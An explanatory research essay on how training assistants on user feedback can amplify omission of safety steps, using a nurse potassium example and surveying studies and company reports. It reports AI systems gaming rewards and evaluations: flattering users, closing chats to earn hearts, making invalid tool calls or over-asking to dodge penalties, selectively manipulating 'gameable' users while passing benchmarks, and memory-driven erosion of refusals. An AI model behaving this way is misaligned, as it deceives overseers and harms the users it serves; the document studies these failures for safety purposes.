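Suppose many nurses compare A, which omits the second check, with B, which keeps it. (All the numbers here are invented.) Hurried nurses cast 30% of the votes and prefer A 90% of the time. The others slightly prefer B, choosing A 45% of the time. A's share of the votes is 0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.45 = 58.5%, and the reward gap is ln(0.585 / 0.415), or about 0.34.

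The gap no longer shows that the nurses disagreed or that hurry affected their choices, and it doesn't reflect the stakes. As *Direct Preference Optimization with an Offset* (2024) points out, the Bradley-Terry model gives the probability that people prefer one answer to another, but not how strongly they prefer it. A nurse's vote for B after seeing a patient die of a potassium error counts as much as another's vote for A to save ten seconds of reading.

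### From a reward gap to a changed assistant

The developer then trains the assistant to make this quantity as large as possible:

average reward − β × (distance from the reference model)

The distance is a standard measure called the Kullback-Leibler divergence. It is zero if the trained assistant gives every answer with the same probability as the reference model, and it grows as the probabilities move apart. The number β (beta) sets the price of moving. Rafailov and colleagues show that the best possible assistant, by this measure, follows a simple rule:

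p_new(A) = p_ref(A) × exp(r(A) / β) / Z

Here p_ref(A) is the probability that the reference model gives answer A to the prompt, and p_new(A) is the probability after training. Z is the sum of p_ref × exp(r / β) over all possible answers, which makes the new probabilities add up to 1. (Their own method, direct preference optimization, skips the separate reward model and trains the assistant on the comparisons, but it aims at the same result.)

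With only two possible answers, Z drops out and the rule becomes easier to read in odds, meaning the probability of A divided by the probability of B:

new odds of A = old odds of A × exp(reward gap / β)

Suppose the reference model leaves out the second check 20% of the time, so the odds of omission are 0.2 / 0.8 = 0.25. With β = 0.1, training multiplies these odds by exp(0.343 / 0.1), or about 31, which raises them to about 7.7. The trained assistant then omits the check 89% of the time, even though the nurses who cast 70% of the votes leaned towards keeping it.

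Training balances reward against a penalty for distance. Counting B's score as zero, an assistant that still omits the check 20% of the time earns an average reward of 0.07 and has no penalty. At 89%, it earns 0.30 with a penalty of 0.11, which leaves 0.19. If it always omitted the check, it would earn 0.34 with a penalty of 0.16, which leaves 0.18, so training stops just short of that.

Without a penalty for moving away from the reference model, a trained model would always give an answer that 51% of raters prefer, an example from Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024) in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*. They also show that the model reproduces the raters' proportions only when β is 1 and the reference model gives every answer with equal probability. Since real reference models never do that, Xiao, Li and colleagues designed a different penalty that makes the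 trained model match the proportions.

In the potassium example, their method would bring the omission rate to 58.5%, which is better than 89% but still nearly three times the starting rate. Rafailov and colleagues argue that a model should not assert a misconception half the time just because half of people believe it. Similarly, a model should not skip a safety step more than half the time just because a small majority of votes went against it.

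A developer who can recognise omissions can correct for them more directly by subtracting a penalty from the reward of any answer that leaves out the step. A penalty of about 0.34, equal to the reward gap, cancels the votes' effect and restores the 20% rate. Reducing the rate to 1% requires a penalty of about 0.66, because lowering the odds from 0.25 to about 0.01 adds 0.1 × ln(0.25 / 0.0101), or about 0.32.

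In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) proved a general version of the first result for assistants that agree with users' false beliefs. They propose a penalty that prevents training from increasing this behaviour while changing the outcome of training as little as possible. They warn that the penalty depends on a detector that will make mistakes, which training may exploit.

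### What the 89% depends on

The result is sensitive to almost everything in the example. Each row of this table changes one assumption and leaves the others alone:

| Change to the example | Omission rate after training |
|---|---|
| None | 89% |
| β is 0.05 | over 99% |
| β is 0.5 | 33% |
| β is 1 | 26% |
| The reference model omits the check 1% of the time | 24% |
| Hurried nurses cast 20% of the votes | 55% |
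| Hurried nurses cast 10% of the votes | 17% |
| Users' votes make up a quarter of the reward, and the rest is neutral about the check | 37% |

The simplest reason the magnification might fail is a larger β. Xiao and colleagues ran experiments at 0.1, 0.5 and 1, so researchers do use all three values. But the effect of β depends on the scale of the rewards, since doubling every reward has the same effect as halving β. The definition of β also varies between papers. *TLRS-DPO* (2026) and Shapira and colleagues use the same rule but multiply the reward by β, so in their formulas a larger β means more magnification.

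Whether training raises or lowers the omission rate depends on the share of votes cast by hurried nurses. If they cast less than about 11% of the votes, A loses overall and training reduces omissions. With no hurried nurses at all, the same procedure would lower the rate from 20% to about 3%. Who votes therefore matters more than it first seemed. If hurried nurses are a third as likely to vote as the others, their share of the votes falls from 30% to 12.5% and the omission rate rises only to 24%. If they are three times as likely to vote, the rate exceeds 99%.

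A starting rate of 20% is not especially pessimistic. *Before You Continue* (2026) tested 13 models on safety problems that depended on timing, and they caught only 30.5% of them. Most of the other replies competently answered the user's question but left the danger in place. Claude Opus 5 did best, missing 15.1%. These misses may not have come from training on users' feedback, but they mean that many assistants already have a habit that such training can strengthen. The training would have much less effect on an assistant that almost never omits a step, at least in a single round.

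Noise also weakens the effect. If only half of the nurses read the answers and the rest vote at random, A's share falls from 58.5% to about 54% and the omission rate reaches 58%. If one in ten reads them, A's share is under 51%, and a developer would need roughly 14,000 comparisons for that lead to be statistically significant at the usual threshold. Real feedback can be very noisy. *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (2025) describes it in its title as "noisy as a learning signal" and includes a real user who praised a model for an answer that broke the model's own safety rules.

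But hurry is a systematic bias, so its effect doesn't average out the way random errors do. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, 2026) makes this distinction in a theoretical analysis of raters under psychological strain. When a state pushes many raters the same way, the shift remains however many votes are collected, and more votes only measure it more precisely. In the paper's example, strain moves the preference for one kind of answer from 50% to 53%, a reward gap of 0.12. With the β and starting rate from the potassium example, that gap would be enough to raise omissions from 20% to 45%. The numbers in both examples are invented, and nobody has measured such a shift.

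They also point out that raters who share working conditions provide less information than the same number of independent raters. With a modest correlation of 0.1 within groups of 200, a thousand raters provide about as much information as 48 independent ones. A developer who saw 58.5% of their votes go to A therefore could not rule out that nurses in general are evenly split, but the reward model would still fit the 58.5%.

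The largest simplification is allowing only two answers. A real assistant can mention the second check in thousands of ways, and at a small β the best-liked wordings dominate. Suppose users would choose one in a hundred of the reference model's reminders over an ordinary reminder 69% of the time, which corresponds to a reward 0.8 higher. The multiplier for that wording is about 3,000. It alone would bring the omission rate back to roughly 20%, because training would favour the well-liked reminder just as it favours the omission. An equally well-liked way of leaving out the check would cancel this effect. Still, training on approval could sometimes preserve a safety step by making the assistant word it in a way that people don't mind.

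The rule also describes the result of a perfect, completed training run, while real runs are imperfect and often stop early. Shapira and colleagues provide some evidence that the rule at least gets the direction of change right. They took factual questions in which the user suggests a wrong answer, generated 64 replies that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the mistake, and scored them with public reward models. On roughly 30–40% of the questions, the agreeing replies scored higher on average. They then had a model write several replies to each question and kept the highest-scoring one. As the number of replies grew, agreement became more common on the questions where the reward model favoured it, and less common on the others.

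So on most questions in that test, stronger selection made the model more truthful. The potassium case may be less favourable, because the nurse both writes the prompt and rates the answer. Shapira and colleagues conjecture that this makes the bias worse, since people favour replies that match what they already think, but they haven't tested it.

### Would it learn to target hurried users?

So far the reward model has applied a single reward gap to all nurses. But its input includes the prompt as well as the answer, and hurried nurses may write differently. If the model could identify them perfectly, it would learn a separate gap for each group. For hurried nurses the gap is ln(0.9 / 0.1), or about 2.2, and the assistant would omit the check almost every time. For the others the gap is slightly negative, and the omission rate would fall to 3%.

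A reward model would rarely get such a clear signal of hurry. Suppose 60% of hurried nurses and 10% of the others write something like "quick question". Among messages with the phrase, A wins 77% of the votes, and the omission rate still rises to nearly 100%. Among messages without it, A wins 52%, and the rate rises from 20% to 38%. The assistant would partly learn both "omit the check" and "omit it for people who seem rushed", but it would learn the second rule much more strongly.

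Assistants can already respond to signs that a user is in a hurry. *Discrete Minds in a Continuous World* (2025) found that nearly all the models it tested wrote shorter answers when the user expressed urgency. Their accuracy hardly changed on easier questions, and five of six models improved on a hard science test, so shorter answers often serve hurried users well. They become a problem if the assistant leaves out the second check, since a rushed nurse is presumably more likely than a rested one to mistype the rate.

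### The experiment with gameable users

*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) provides the best evidence that feedback training can produce targeting. Williams and colleagues trained Llama 3 8B, an earlier version of the model that Peng and colleagues retrained, on feedback from a second language model that played the user and rated each reply from 1 to 10. They treated the best-rated sixteenth of conversations as thumbs-up and the worst-rated sixteenth as thumbs-down, trained on those, and repeated the cycle. Their training method has its own β, which they set to 0.1, but it uses single ratings instead of comparisons, so the odds formula above doesn't apply exactly.

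They built four settings in which users would reward bad behaviour:

| Setting | What users rewarded | What the model learned |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy-style chat | Support for a harmful habit, such as gambling or drug use | To encourage the habit and leave out its consequences |
| Booking a trip or a table | Not hearing that the booking tool had failed, which they couldn't see | To claim success, or to talk the user out of booking |
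| Advice on a risky choice | Encouragement, because the choice felt good in the short term | To leave out the dangers |
| Political questions | Agreement | To endorse even extreme views |

The original model mostly behaved well, but it misbehaved in some of the advice conversations and flattered users' politics to some extent. Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds of training. The same pattern appeared in Google's Gemma 2 models with up to 27 billion parameters. In two of the four settings, the model learned, among other things, to leave out a warning, which is similar to the omission in Answer A.

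In the therapy setting, Williams and colleagues then made only some users "gameable", meaning they would rate harmful replies highly. The model saw short notes on each user, which described gameable users as gullible or dependent on the chatbot and the others as independent. Even when only 2% of users were gameable, the model learned to encourage those users' harmful habits and to behave properly with everyone else.

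A small minority can have this effect because, once the reward depends on context, the majority's feedback no longer outweighs the minority's. Each group in effect trains how the assistant behaves towards that group. The developer needs to worry about whether the minority supplies enough examples to learn from, and 2% of a large product's users would supply a great many.

Follow-up tests used equal numbers of gameable and other users and varied the clue that distinguished them. In one, the notes on users differed only in favourite colour, which was red for gameable users and blue for the rest. The model learned to use this clue faster than it had learned to use gullibility, perhaps because a note that someone is gullible makes a safety-trained model more careful. In another, both kinds of user opened with identical messages, so the model had to use the rest of the conversation to tell them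 apart. It behaved harmfully in 75% of conversations with gameable users and 20% of those with the others. When the opening messages differed only subtly, the model struggled to separate the groups in a single exchange but could do so in two.

This suggests that a nurse's clinical abbreviations, missing punctuation or the hour of the night could serve as the clue, even without the word "hurry", if those go with votes for shorter answers. A nurse who abbreviates out of habit would then get the same treatment as one who is rushed. It also suggests that a nurse who asks one plain question and leaves is hard to target.

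These results are evidence that training can have this effect, but only weak evidence of how often it does. None of the feedback came from humans. Williams and colleagues call parts of their settings unrealistic, including the assumption that risky choices lead to better ratings later. The models were small and are now old. However, they had to overcome their safety training to recommend drugs to an addict, and that training is much less of an obstacle to leaving a line about a second nurse out of a correct answer. The effect showed little sign of fading at 2%, so that figure doesn't establish a threshold.

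### Why targeted omission is harder to find

If an assistant drops the check in 89% of all answers, anyone who asks it ten potassium questions will notice. Suppose instead that only 2% of the nurses are hurried and that the reward model can identify them perfectly. The assistant omits the check for all of those nurses and for about 3% of the rest, so the overall omission rate falls from 20% before training to about 5%. A developer who watches the average would conclude that training on feedback had made the assistant safer, which would be true for the 98% of users who aren't hurried.

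Random sampling doesn't help much. Among 1,000 answers from ordinary use, about 20 would go to hurried nurses and lack the check, mixed in with about 32 other omissions. Someone would have to think to sort the failures by how rushed the user seemed. A penalty tuned to the average would fail for the same reason. The penalty of 0.66 that cut omissions to 1% in the first example leaves the rate for hurried nurses at practically 100%, because the gap there is 2.2.

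Williams and colleagues found that their most harmful models scored about the same as the original on standard benchmarks for toxicity and sycophancy. When only 2% of users were gameable, even that small difference disappeared. They also mixed safety examples into the training data, up to three-quarters of the total. In the therapy setting this barely reduced the harm, but it improved the benchmark scores, so the model looked safer than it was.

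Other kinds of training can produce conditional behaviour. *Story Imprinting* (2026) describes a version of OpenAI's GPT-4.1 trained on stories about sabotage. It recommended unsafe options to users who had insulted it but almost never to polite ones, so a tester who was always polite would have passed the model.

A developer can check for this by sending the same question twice, once with a sign of hurry and once without, and comparing the omission rates. *Addressing Benchmarking Gaps in Large Language Models for Health and Medicine* (2025) includes prompts that a developer could use for the hurried version. In one, a user's father is going to use a home-made mouth rinse in 30 seconds, before a wedding, and the time pressure could lead the model to skip the advice to ask a dentist first. This test would catch an assistant that responds to explicit urgency, but it could miss one that responds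 to abbreviations or the time of day. The favourite-colour result gives developers reason to worry about such indirect clues. Drawing the prompts from real conversations and grouping them by many features of the user would be slower but would cover more of the possible clues.

Auditors can also question the model. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) tests a very similar case, a model with a hidden habit of answering practical questions without mentioning a risk the user had raised. Some of its probes are the start of a confession, such as "the real reason I skip the safety warning in those cases is", which the model then completes. This works best for auditors who already suspect the habit. When Williams and colleagues confronted their model about treating users differently, it tended either to end the conversation or to admit doing so.

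### Drift without retraining

An assistant can also change without being retrained if it keeps a memory of past conversations and reads it before answering. Business accounts that OpenAI excludes from training by default would be safe from everything described so far, but an assistant with a memory could still pick up a ward's shortcuts from its past conversations there.

Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Your Agent May Misevolve*, studied agents that improve themselves as they work. In the first of two experiments on memory, a coding agent built on Qwen3-Coder-480B, a large open model, worked through three rounds of ordinary software problems and wrote down the strategies that had helped. When the researchers then asked for harmful code, the agent refused 54.4% of requests, down from 99.4% without the notes. The share of requests for which it produced working harmful code rose from 0.6%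 to 20.6%. The notes came from legitimate tasks, so a memory can weaken a safeguard without containing anything about safety.

The second experiment is closer to the nurse's ward. Shao and colleagues wrote 40 cases in sales, customer service, medicine and finance, each with a record of what an agent had done before and how people had rated it. In the medical example, earlier patients had rated reassurance and breathing exercises highly. The agent, running on Gemini 2.5 Pro, then offered the same to a patient who had been shot. On average, seven leading models of the time chose the action with the good ratings over the one that served the person in 71.8% of cases. Without the record, none of them gave an unsafe answer.

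The researchers also followed one customer-service agent through 100 simulated conversations, testing it every ten. It behaved well until the sixtieth, then abruptly began to misbehave. Between the fiftieth and the sixtieth, it had granted an unreasonable refund and received a high rating, after which it associated refunds with high ratings. By contrast, safety declined gradually when models retrained themselves on their own output.

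The test used a single agent and ten questions at each point, so the exact timing of the change means little. But it does show that the mechanism differs from the one in the formulas. No reward model averages many users' votes, and no β keeps the assistant near its starting point, so feedback from one grateful nurse could in principle be enough to change its behavior. The change is also limited to whoever shares that memory, and deleting the memory should undo it.

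Shao and colleagues also tried a milder remedy. They told the agents to treat their memories as references and decide each case for themselves, and the average rate of unsafe choices fell from 71.8% to 51.4%. A developer would have trouble noticing the problem, because an assistant with an empty memory would pass every test. To catch it, the tests would have to include memories built up on real wards, which are likely to contain patients' details.

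## What happened when companies trained on user feedback

Williams and colleagues used language models to simulate the gameable users in their experiment. OpenAI, Meta and Cursor, which makes a code editor, have trained released products on the reactions of real people and published accounts of what went wrong. The companies chose what to leave out (OpenAI, for instance, gives no reward weights), but their accounts are still the best evidence on premise 4 from outside the laboratory.

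### OpenAI's thumbs reward

By April 2025, OpenAI had released five major updates to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT. For each update, it tested many small training changes separately and then combined them into one model. The 25 April update included changes to the use of feedback, memory and fresher data, and added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as a new reward.

The resulting model was noticeably more sycophantic. According to OpenAI, it flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. The company's early assessment was that each change had looked beneficial alone, but together they had weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. Adding a term to the reward formula likewise leaves the existing terms with relatively less influence. OpenAI also thought the thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings had probably increased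 the sycophancy, because users sometimes favour agreeable answers.

OpenAI had several chances to notice the sycophancy before the release. Its automated tests looked good, but none of the ones it used to decide whether to release the model measured sycophancy. It then ran an A/B test, comparing the reactions of a small group of users given the new model with those of people using the old one. The test users seemed to like the update. Some expert testers thought the model "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI released it based on the users' response and later called this the wrong decision.

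The A/B test was poorly suited to detecting the problem because OpenAI's A/B tests measure thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage, and the model had been trained to earn thumbs-up ratings. If nurses upvote answers about potassium that omit the second check, an assistant that has learned to omit it will do better on such a test than one that hasn't.

OpenAI finished the rollout on a Friday and watched early usage and user feedback over the weekend. By Sunday the company could see that something was wrong, and that night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions the model reads before each conversation. On Monday it began returning users to the previous version. It has since added sycophancy tests to its release process. It also promised to block a launch over bad behaviour even when the A/B results look good, and to give testers' impressions more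 weight.

OpenAI's account doesn't prove that training on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings makes assistants sycophantic, though people often cite this episode as proof. OpenAI released several changes together and has not published a comparison with a version that lacked only the thumbs reward. People also notice flattery easily, as when a chatbot praises a terrible idea. If the assistant had instead left out a line about a second nurse's check, the omission could easily have gone unnoticed that weekend.

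### Hearts at Meta

Meta ran a cleaner experiment, in which only the weight on users' reactions changed. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) used Love reactions, the hearts that people can attach to a Meta AI chatbot's answer by pressing and holding on it. People do this for about one message in 1,000. Meta chose Love reactions partly because they were slightly better than thumbs-ups at predicting whether a new user would still be active in the second week.

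The researchers trained a reward model on a million examples, a tenth of them with hearts, to predict whether an answer would get one. Every answer without a heart counted as a negative example, including all those that users had simply read and found useful. They then trained three versions of Llama 3 70B, with fixed weights of 0.7 on a helpfulness reward and 0.3 on a safety reward, and a different weight on hearts in each:

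| Version | Weight on hearts | Hearts in the live test | Helpfulness score | Answers containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 0 | – | – | 0.72% |
| Moderate | 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| Aggressive | 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

Each version answered at least a million prompts from real users. Hearts are so rare that the 28% rise amounts to only 28 more hearts per 100,000 messages. The moderate version's gain could be anywhere from about 1% to 19%.

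The "bye" column shows reward hacking, which means raising a score in a way the designers didn't intend. Users often give a heart as a conversation ends, and messages containing "bye" in the training data were twice as likely as the average message to receive a heart. The retrained models therefore began closing conversations. The aggressive version repeatedly said goodbye to someone who was typing gibberish.

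Han and colleagues also found that both retrained versions asked roughly half as many follow-up questions as the baseline. Average answer length changed by at most 2%, so shorter answers don't explain the drop. They counted questions at the end of an answer, such as "How can I help you further?", and most people could do without those. But Answer B's question about the blood result also comes after the answer, and a reward model couldn't learn from the hearts to treat it differently. In one of their examples, though, the reward model gave a higher score to a reply that offered an unhappy user a list of support resources than to one that ended by asking what was on the user's mind. This suggests that users may welcome a safety message if it is kind.

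As in WildReward, the reward model sometimes penalised proper refusals. Peng and colleagues had largely fixed this by correcting a few labels. Han and colleagues tried filtering their data with a small safety classifier, but it barely helped, possibly because the data contained no complaints to look for, only responses without a heart. They left the data unfiltered and relied on the separate safety reward, but safety scores still fell in both retrained versions. The paper's summary describes the 28% gain as coming "while maintaining helpfulness and safety", which is hard to reconcile with a 16% drop in the helpfulness score.

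Han and colleagues found the changes by reading answers, running a program that measures how positive a text sounds, and counting words. They say these methods don't scale and miss finer changes, which would presumably include a dropped safety step. They judged that the moderate weight gave the better balance, and suggested that a later version could reward hearts only on answers that already score well for helpfulness.

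The gains in hearts were largest in role-play, relationship support and casual chat, and the reward model was poor at distinguishing factual answers from false ones. Few nurses are likely to react with a heart to an answer about an infusion rate. The experiment is good evidence that giving a small weight to a rare reaction can change how often an assistant asks questions, but it provides very little evidence about which safety steps professionals would reward.

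### Why clarifying questions got fewer thumbs-ups

Another team at Meta found a reason why training on feedback could stop a model from asking questions, even if nobody minds being asked. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes 15 successive versions of the model behind the AI characters that people create and chat with on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. The main reward came from trained annotators, who compared pairs of answers. The team also trained models to predict what users would do next, such as continue the conversation, attach a heart, or give a thumbs-up or thumbs-down.

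Users often didn't give a thumbs-up when the assistant asked a clarifying question, but did when it later gave a concrete answer. The model that predicted thumbs-ups therefore gave wordy answers higher scores than questions, including questions that had made the good answer possible.

Suppose, using invented figures, that 6% of nurses upvote a potassium rate that the assistant gives straight away. If it asks for the blood result first, 1% upvote the question and 10% upvote the better-fitting answer that follows. Asking first then gets 11 upvotes per 100 conversations, while answering at once gets six. But a reward model that scores one message at a time compares 1% with 6%, so it gives a higher score to answering at once. Nie and colleagues' training worked one message at a time, with the earlier conversation fixed, so a question would have got no credit for the answer it led to. Answer B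 would be at less of a disadvantage than a bare question, because it gives the rate in the same message.

This can happen even when users are not in a hurry and don't dislike being asked. A nurse could be glad of the assistant's question, answer it, upvote the result and still help train the assistant to stop asking. Premise 4 could therefore be true even on a ward where premise 2 is false.

Nie and colleagues noticed other distortions in the same signals:

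- Thumbs-ups cluster at the end of conversations, among the thank-yous and good-nights, so a model trained on them learns to flatter.
- The ratio of positive to negative reactions differs a lot between, for example, romantic role-play and image generation, and a model can predict reactions fairly well by recognising the topic.
- The mood of earlier messages affects the score of the latest one.

They concluded that these signals were unsuitable as a direct reward, and kept the thumbs-up and continuation models only to help rank candidate answers when choosing training examples. The evidence comes from what they call a small-scale study, and they don't report how much lower the thumbs-up model scored questions.

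Their best-known failure, version 12, had a different cause. Before each release, they measured how often a reward model scored the new version's answers above the old version's. Successful versions usually won 50–65% of these comparisons. Version 12 won 70.7% on conversations from real users but only 43.7% on those from internal testers. In the week-long live test, engagement depth, which measures how much people used the characters among those who used them at all, fell by 2.9%. Engagement breadth, which measures how regularly people used them, hardly changed.

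The reward model that scored version 12 so highly was trained on annotators' comparisons rather than thumbs ratings. Training had pushed the assistant towards answers that this reward model couldn't score reliably, and emoji use rose sharply. So a developer who replaces hurried users with careful annotators still has a reward model that training can exploit. Nie and colleagues then kept the win rate below 65%, and ideally near 60%, and treated a gap between the two win rates as a warning. They also changed the annotators' guidelines and the mix of training data to reduce emojis. Version 14 then raised breadth by 8.8% and depth by 11.2%.

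These limits would do little to protect the potassium answers, because potassium questions make up a tiny share of any chatbot's traffic. An assistant could drop the second check from all of them without noticeably changing its overall win rate.

A smaller experiment in the same paper suggests that removing a bias from the reward may not remove it from the assistant's answers. The researchers hid emojis from the reward model, so using them could no longer increase the reward. Over 120 training steps, the average number of emojis per answer still rose from 0.2 to 0.48, because the assistant imitated the style of earlier messages in the conversation. If the same is true of safety steps, an assistant might keep omitting them in a long conversation where earlier answers omitted them, even after the developer had corrected the reward.

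### Cursor's five-hour loop

Composer is Cursor's model for editing a programmer's files and running commands. In *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, March 2026), the company describes how it trains Composer on live use. It reports collecting billions of tokens (the word fragments that models process) from users' sessions, turning what the users did into rewards, updating the model, testing it, and releasing it. A full cycle takes about five hours, so users can get several new versions in a day.

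In an A/B test of Composer 1.5, the model's edits were 2.28% more likely to stay in the user's code. Dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%, and response delays fell by 10.3%. The gains are modest, Cursor published no error margins, and it has since replaced this version. The results still suggest that implicit feedback from people at work can improve an assistant on what that feedback measures.

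Cursor also reports two cases of reward hacking. Composer often has to call a tool, for instance to read a file. Cursor originally threw away examples with invalid calls, so Composer learned to make invalid calls on tasks it was likely to fail, to avoid a penalty. Cursor fixed this by counting invalid calls as failures.

In the other case, Composer learned to put off risky edits by asking clarifying questions. Part of the reward depended on the edits it made, so it could not lose reward on code it didn't write. Cursor wants Composer to ask when a request is ambiguous, but nothing in the reward discouraged it from asking too often, and the share of responses containing edits would have kept falling steeply. Engineers noticed the trend in their monitoring and changed the reward function, though they don't say how.

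An earlier Cursor product shows a milder effect. Cursor trained Tab, its autocomplete, on whether programmers accepted its suggestions. The new model made 21% fewer suggestions and had a 28% higher acceptance rate. If people typed as much as before, they accepted almost exactly the same number of suggestions (0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01). Most of the improvement therefore came from withholding suggestions that programmers were unlikely to accept. This is useful in autocomplete, but an assistant that learned to do the same with safety reminders would drop the ones people rarely act on, and reminders about checks that nearly always find nothing would be among the first it dropped.

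### The same question under two rewards

The thumbs model at Meta scored clarifying questions too low, and Cursor's reward led to too many of them. The difference needn't have come from what the two groups of users liked. Suppose an assistant can either act now, by answering or editing, or ask a question first. If it acts, it succeeds with probability s and earns 1, and otherwise it fails and loses c. A question earns nothing and costs nothing. Acting is then worth s − (1 − s)c on average, so asking pays whenever

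s < c / (1 + c)

| What a failure costs (c) | When the assistant does better to ask |
|---|---|
| 0 (only thumbs-ups count) | Never |
| 1 (as much as a success earns) | When success is less than 50% likely |
| 3 | When success is less than 75% likely |

When only thumbs-ups count, a failed answer and a question both earn zero, so the assistant has no reason to ask. If failures carry a penalty c, the assistant can avoid it by asking. It will then ask even about a clear request if the task is hard, which is roughly what Composer did. A developer can discourage this by penalizing each needless question by q. This lowers the threshold, so the assistant asks only when its chance of success is below (c − q)/(1 + c), which is 30% when c = 1 and q = 0.4.

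Whether training on user feedback removes questions or adds them depends on what the reward counts. For safety steps, the important number is c, which includes only the failures that reach the developer's log. A broken edit usually gets there quickly, because Cursor's users typically respond within an hour. But a mistyped potassium rate may injure a patient without anyone connecting the injury to a chatbot conversation, let alone reporting it to the chatbot's developer. So c stays close to zero no matter how serious the harm is, which puts the nurse's assistant in the top row of the table.

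### Do real users make reward hacking harder?

Jackson and colleagues acknowledge that live training gives a model more ways to cheat, but argue that cheating is harder to get away with. A model that cheats in a simulated environment gets a higher score, whereas real users have work to do and are less forgiving, so in their view each attempted hack becomes a bug report. Models in simulations can also sometimes tell that their environment is fake and then try tricks to get a better reward, according to Federico Cassano, Cursor's research lead, in Sequoia Capital's *How Cursor Trained Composer on Fireworks*.

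Some evidence from the other companies supports Cursor. Meta's version 12 scored well on the reward model, but real users then spent less time with it. User feedback helped OpenAI recognise its mistake within days of releasing the flattering version of GPT-4o to everyone.

But OpenAI's smaller group of test users had liked that model, and at Meta, hearts rose most for the version with the worst hacking. Cursor's own examples don't support its case much either. Programmers were presumably annoyed when a broken tool call ruined a task, but Cursor was discarding those examples, so their annoyance never affected the reward. Engineers watching a chart, rather than users, caught the surplus of questions.

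The argument also depends on a condition that Jackson and colleagues state openly, that the reward "truly captures what users want". Even a reward that did so would leave out everyone else's interests. An edit with a hidden security flaw can stay in a codebase for months and count as a success the whole time, while putting customers' data at risk. The sessions with Gemini showed that developers don't reliably notice such flaws. Rapid updates make this worse, because at one version every five hours, a fault that surfaces after 30 days could come to light 144 versions later.

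Cursor's claim is plausible for hacks that soon cause the user a problem, like a broken tool call. It doesn't hold when the user welcomes an omission or can't see it, as tends to be the case with skipped safety steps.

None of the four cases isolates rushed professionals. Meta's users were mostly chatting for company or entertainment, and OpenAI didn't separate people at work from other users. Cursor comes closest, since many of its users are programmers doing their jobs, but it reports nothing about deadlines or about whether Composer became less likely to run tests or suggest a backup. Cursor says it is exploring versions of Composer for particular organisations. A firm that is always behind schedule could then get an assistant trained on its own shortcuts. Comparing that assistant with one from a less rushed firm would be a fair test of premise 4.

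### The decline of medical disclaimers

Medical disclaimers have become much rarer across the industry, by at least one measure. Sharma, Alaa and Daneshjou (2025), in *A Systematic Analysis of Declining Medical Safety Messaging in Generative AI Models*, put 500 common medical questions to models released between 2022 and 2025, three times each. They searched the answers for explicit statements that the model was not a medical professional and could not replace one. The share of answers with such a disclaimer fell from 26.3% for the 2022 model to 12.4% for models from 2023, 7.5% for 2024 and 0.97% for 2025.

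No one has shown that user feedback contributed to the decline in disclaimers, though the decline looks like what premise 4 predicts if users find disclaimers tiresome and training on their reactions removes them. Sharma and colleagues say they cannot attribute the decline to particular changes, because developers don't publish how their models' safety features work. Other explanations fit equally well. MIT researcher Pat Pataranutaporn suggests in O'Donnell's *AI companies have stopped warning you that their chatbots aren't doctors* that companies competing for users may drop disclaimers to win their trust. Developers may also have decided that better models needed fewer warnings. Among models that interpret medical images, the more accurate ones included fewer disclaimers, with a correlation of −0.64.

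The size of the decline is also less certain than it appears from the headline figures. The 2022 figure comes from only one model, GPT-3.5 Turbo. Models from the same year differed widely. Gemini 1.5 Flash included disclaimers in 57.2% of its answers, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet in 2.5%. For medical images, Sharma and colleagues report a fall from 19.6% in 2023 to 1.05% in 2025. Yet one of the four image models from 2025, Gemini 2.0 Flash, gave disclaimers for 26% to 69% of images, depending on the type. A simple average of the four models would be about 10%.

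Other researchers have found far higher rates in models from the same period. In *Potential and Pitfalls of Multimodal Large Language Models*, a test of chatbots on hip X-rays of children with cerebral palsy, GPT-4o gave a disclaimer in 96.9% of its answers. Sharma and colleagues found none when the November 2024 version of GPT-4o answered questions about mammograms. *Discordance Between Textual Reasoning and Visual Interpretation in Large Language Models*, on low back pain, reports disclaimers in 82.8% of answers to text questions but 28% of answers about images. The rate evidently depends heavily on the wording of the prompt, the task and the definition of a disclaimer.

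Sharma and colleagues' definition of a disclaimer excluded advice to see a doctor, which is the part of a medical answer most likely to protect a patient. *Disclaimers and Referral Patterns for Medical Advice Across Urgency Levels* (Reis, Agha-Mir-Salim and colleagues, 2026) did count this advice. In July 2025, the researchers gave 227 questions from real patients to GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4, Grok 3 and DeepSeek V3. Of the 908 answers, 97% indicated that the patient should consult a professional, and the advice was more pressing when the case was more urgent. GPT-4o graded the answers, and its grades agreed only moderately well with those of two doctors on some models' answers. The models may therefore have stopped describing their own limits while still telling people to see a doctor.

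For a nurse, "I am not a doctor" is nearly redundant. It tells the nurse nothing new and doesn't prompt anyone to check the pump. The disclaimer rate also had little room to fall in the nurse's case. Even the 2022 model included a disclaimer in only 0.3% of answers about medication safety and drug interactions, the category closest to the potassium question.

Developers that keep old versions of their models could test whether feedback had a role. They could ask versions trained with and without the user-feedback reward the same medical questions, then count the warnings, follow-up questions and referrals in the answers separately.

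## Drug-safety alerts and the doctors who override them

For more than twenty years, hospitals have recorded how doctors respond to safety warnings. When a doctor orders a drug on a computer, the software checks the order against the patient's record and a database of rules. It displays an alert if, for example, the dose looks too high or the patient is allergic to the drug. The doctor can change the order, or override the alert and go ahead anyway.

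An override is implicit feedback from a busy professional about a safety step. Some researchers have trained models on overrides to decide which alerts doctors should see. This is the closest precedent for an assistant that learns from nurses' reactions to leave out the second check. It is mainly relevant to premise 3, because reviewers have gone back to patients' records to find out whether the doctors were right to override the alerts.

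### How often doctors override

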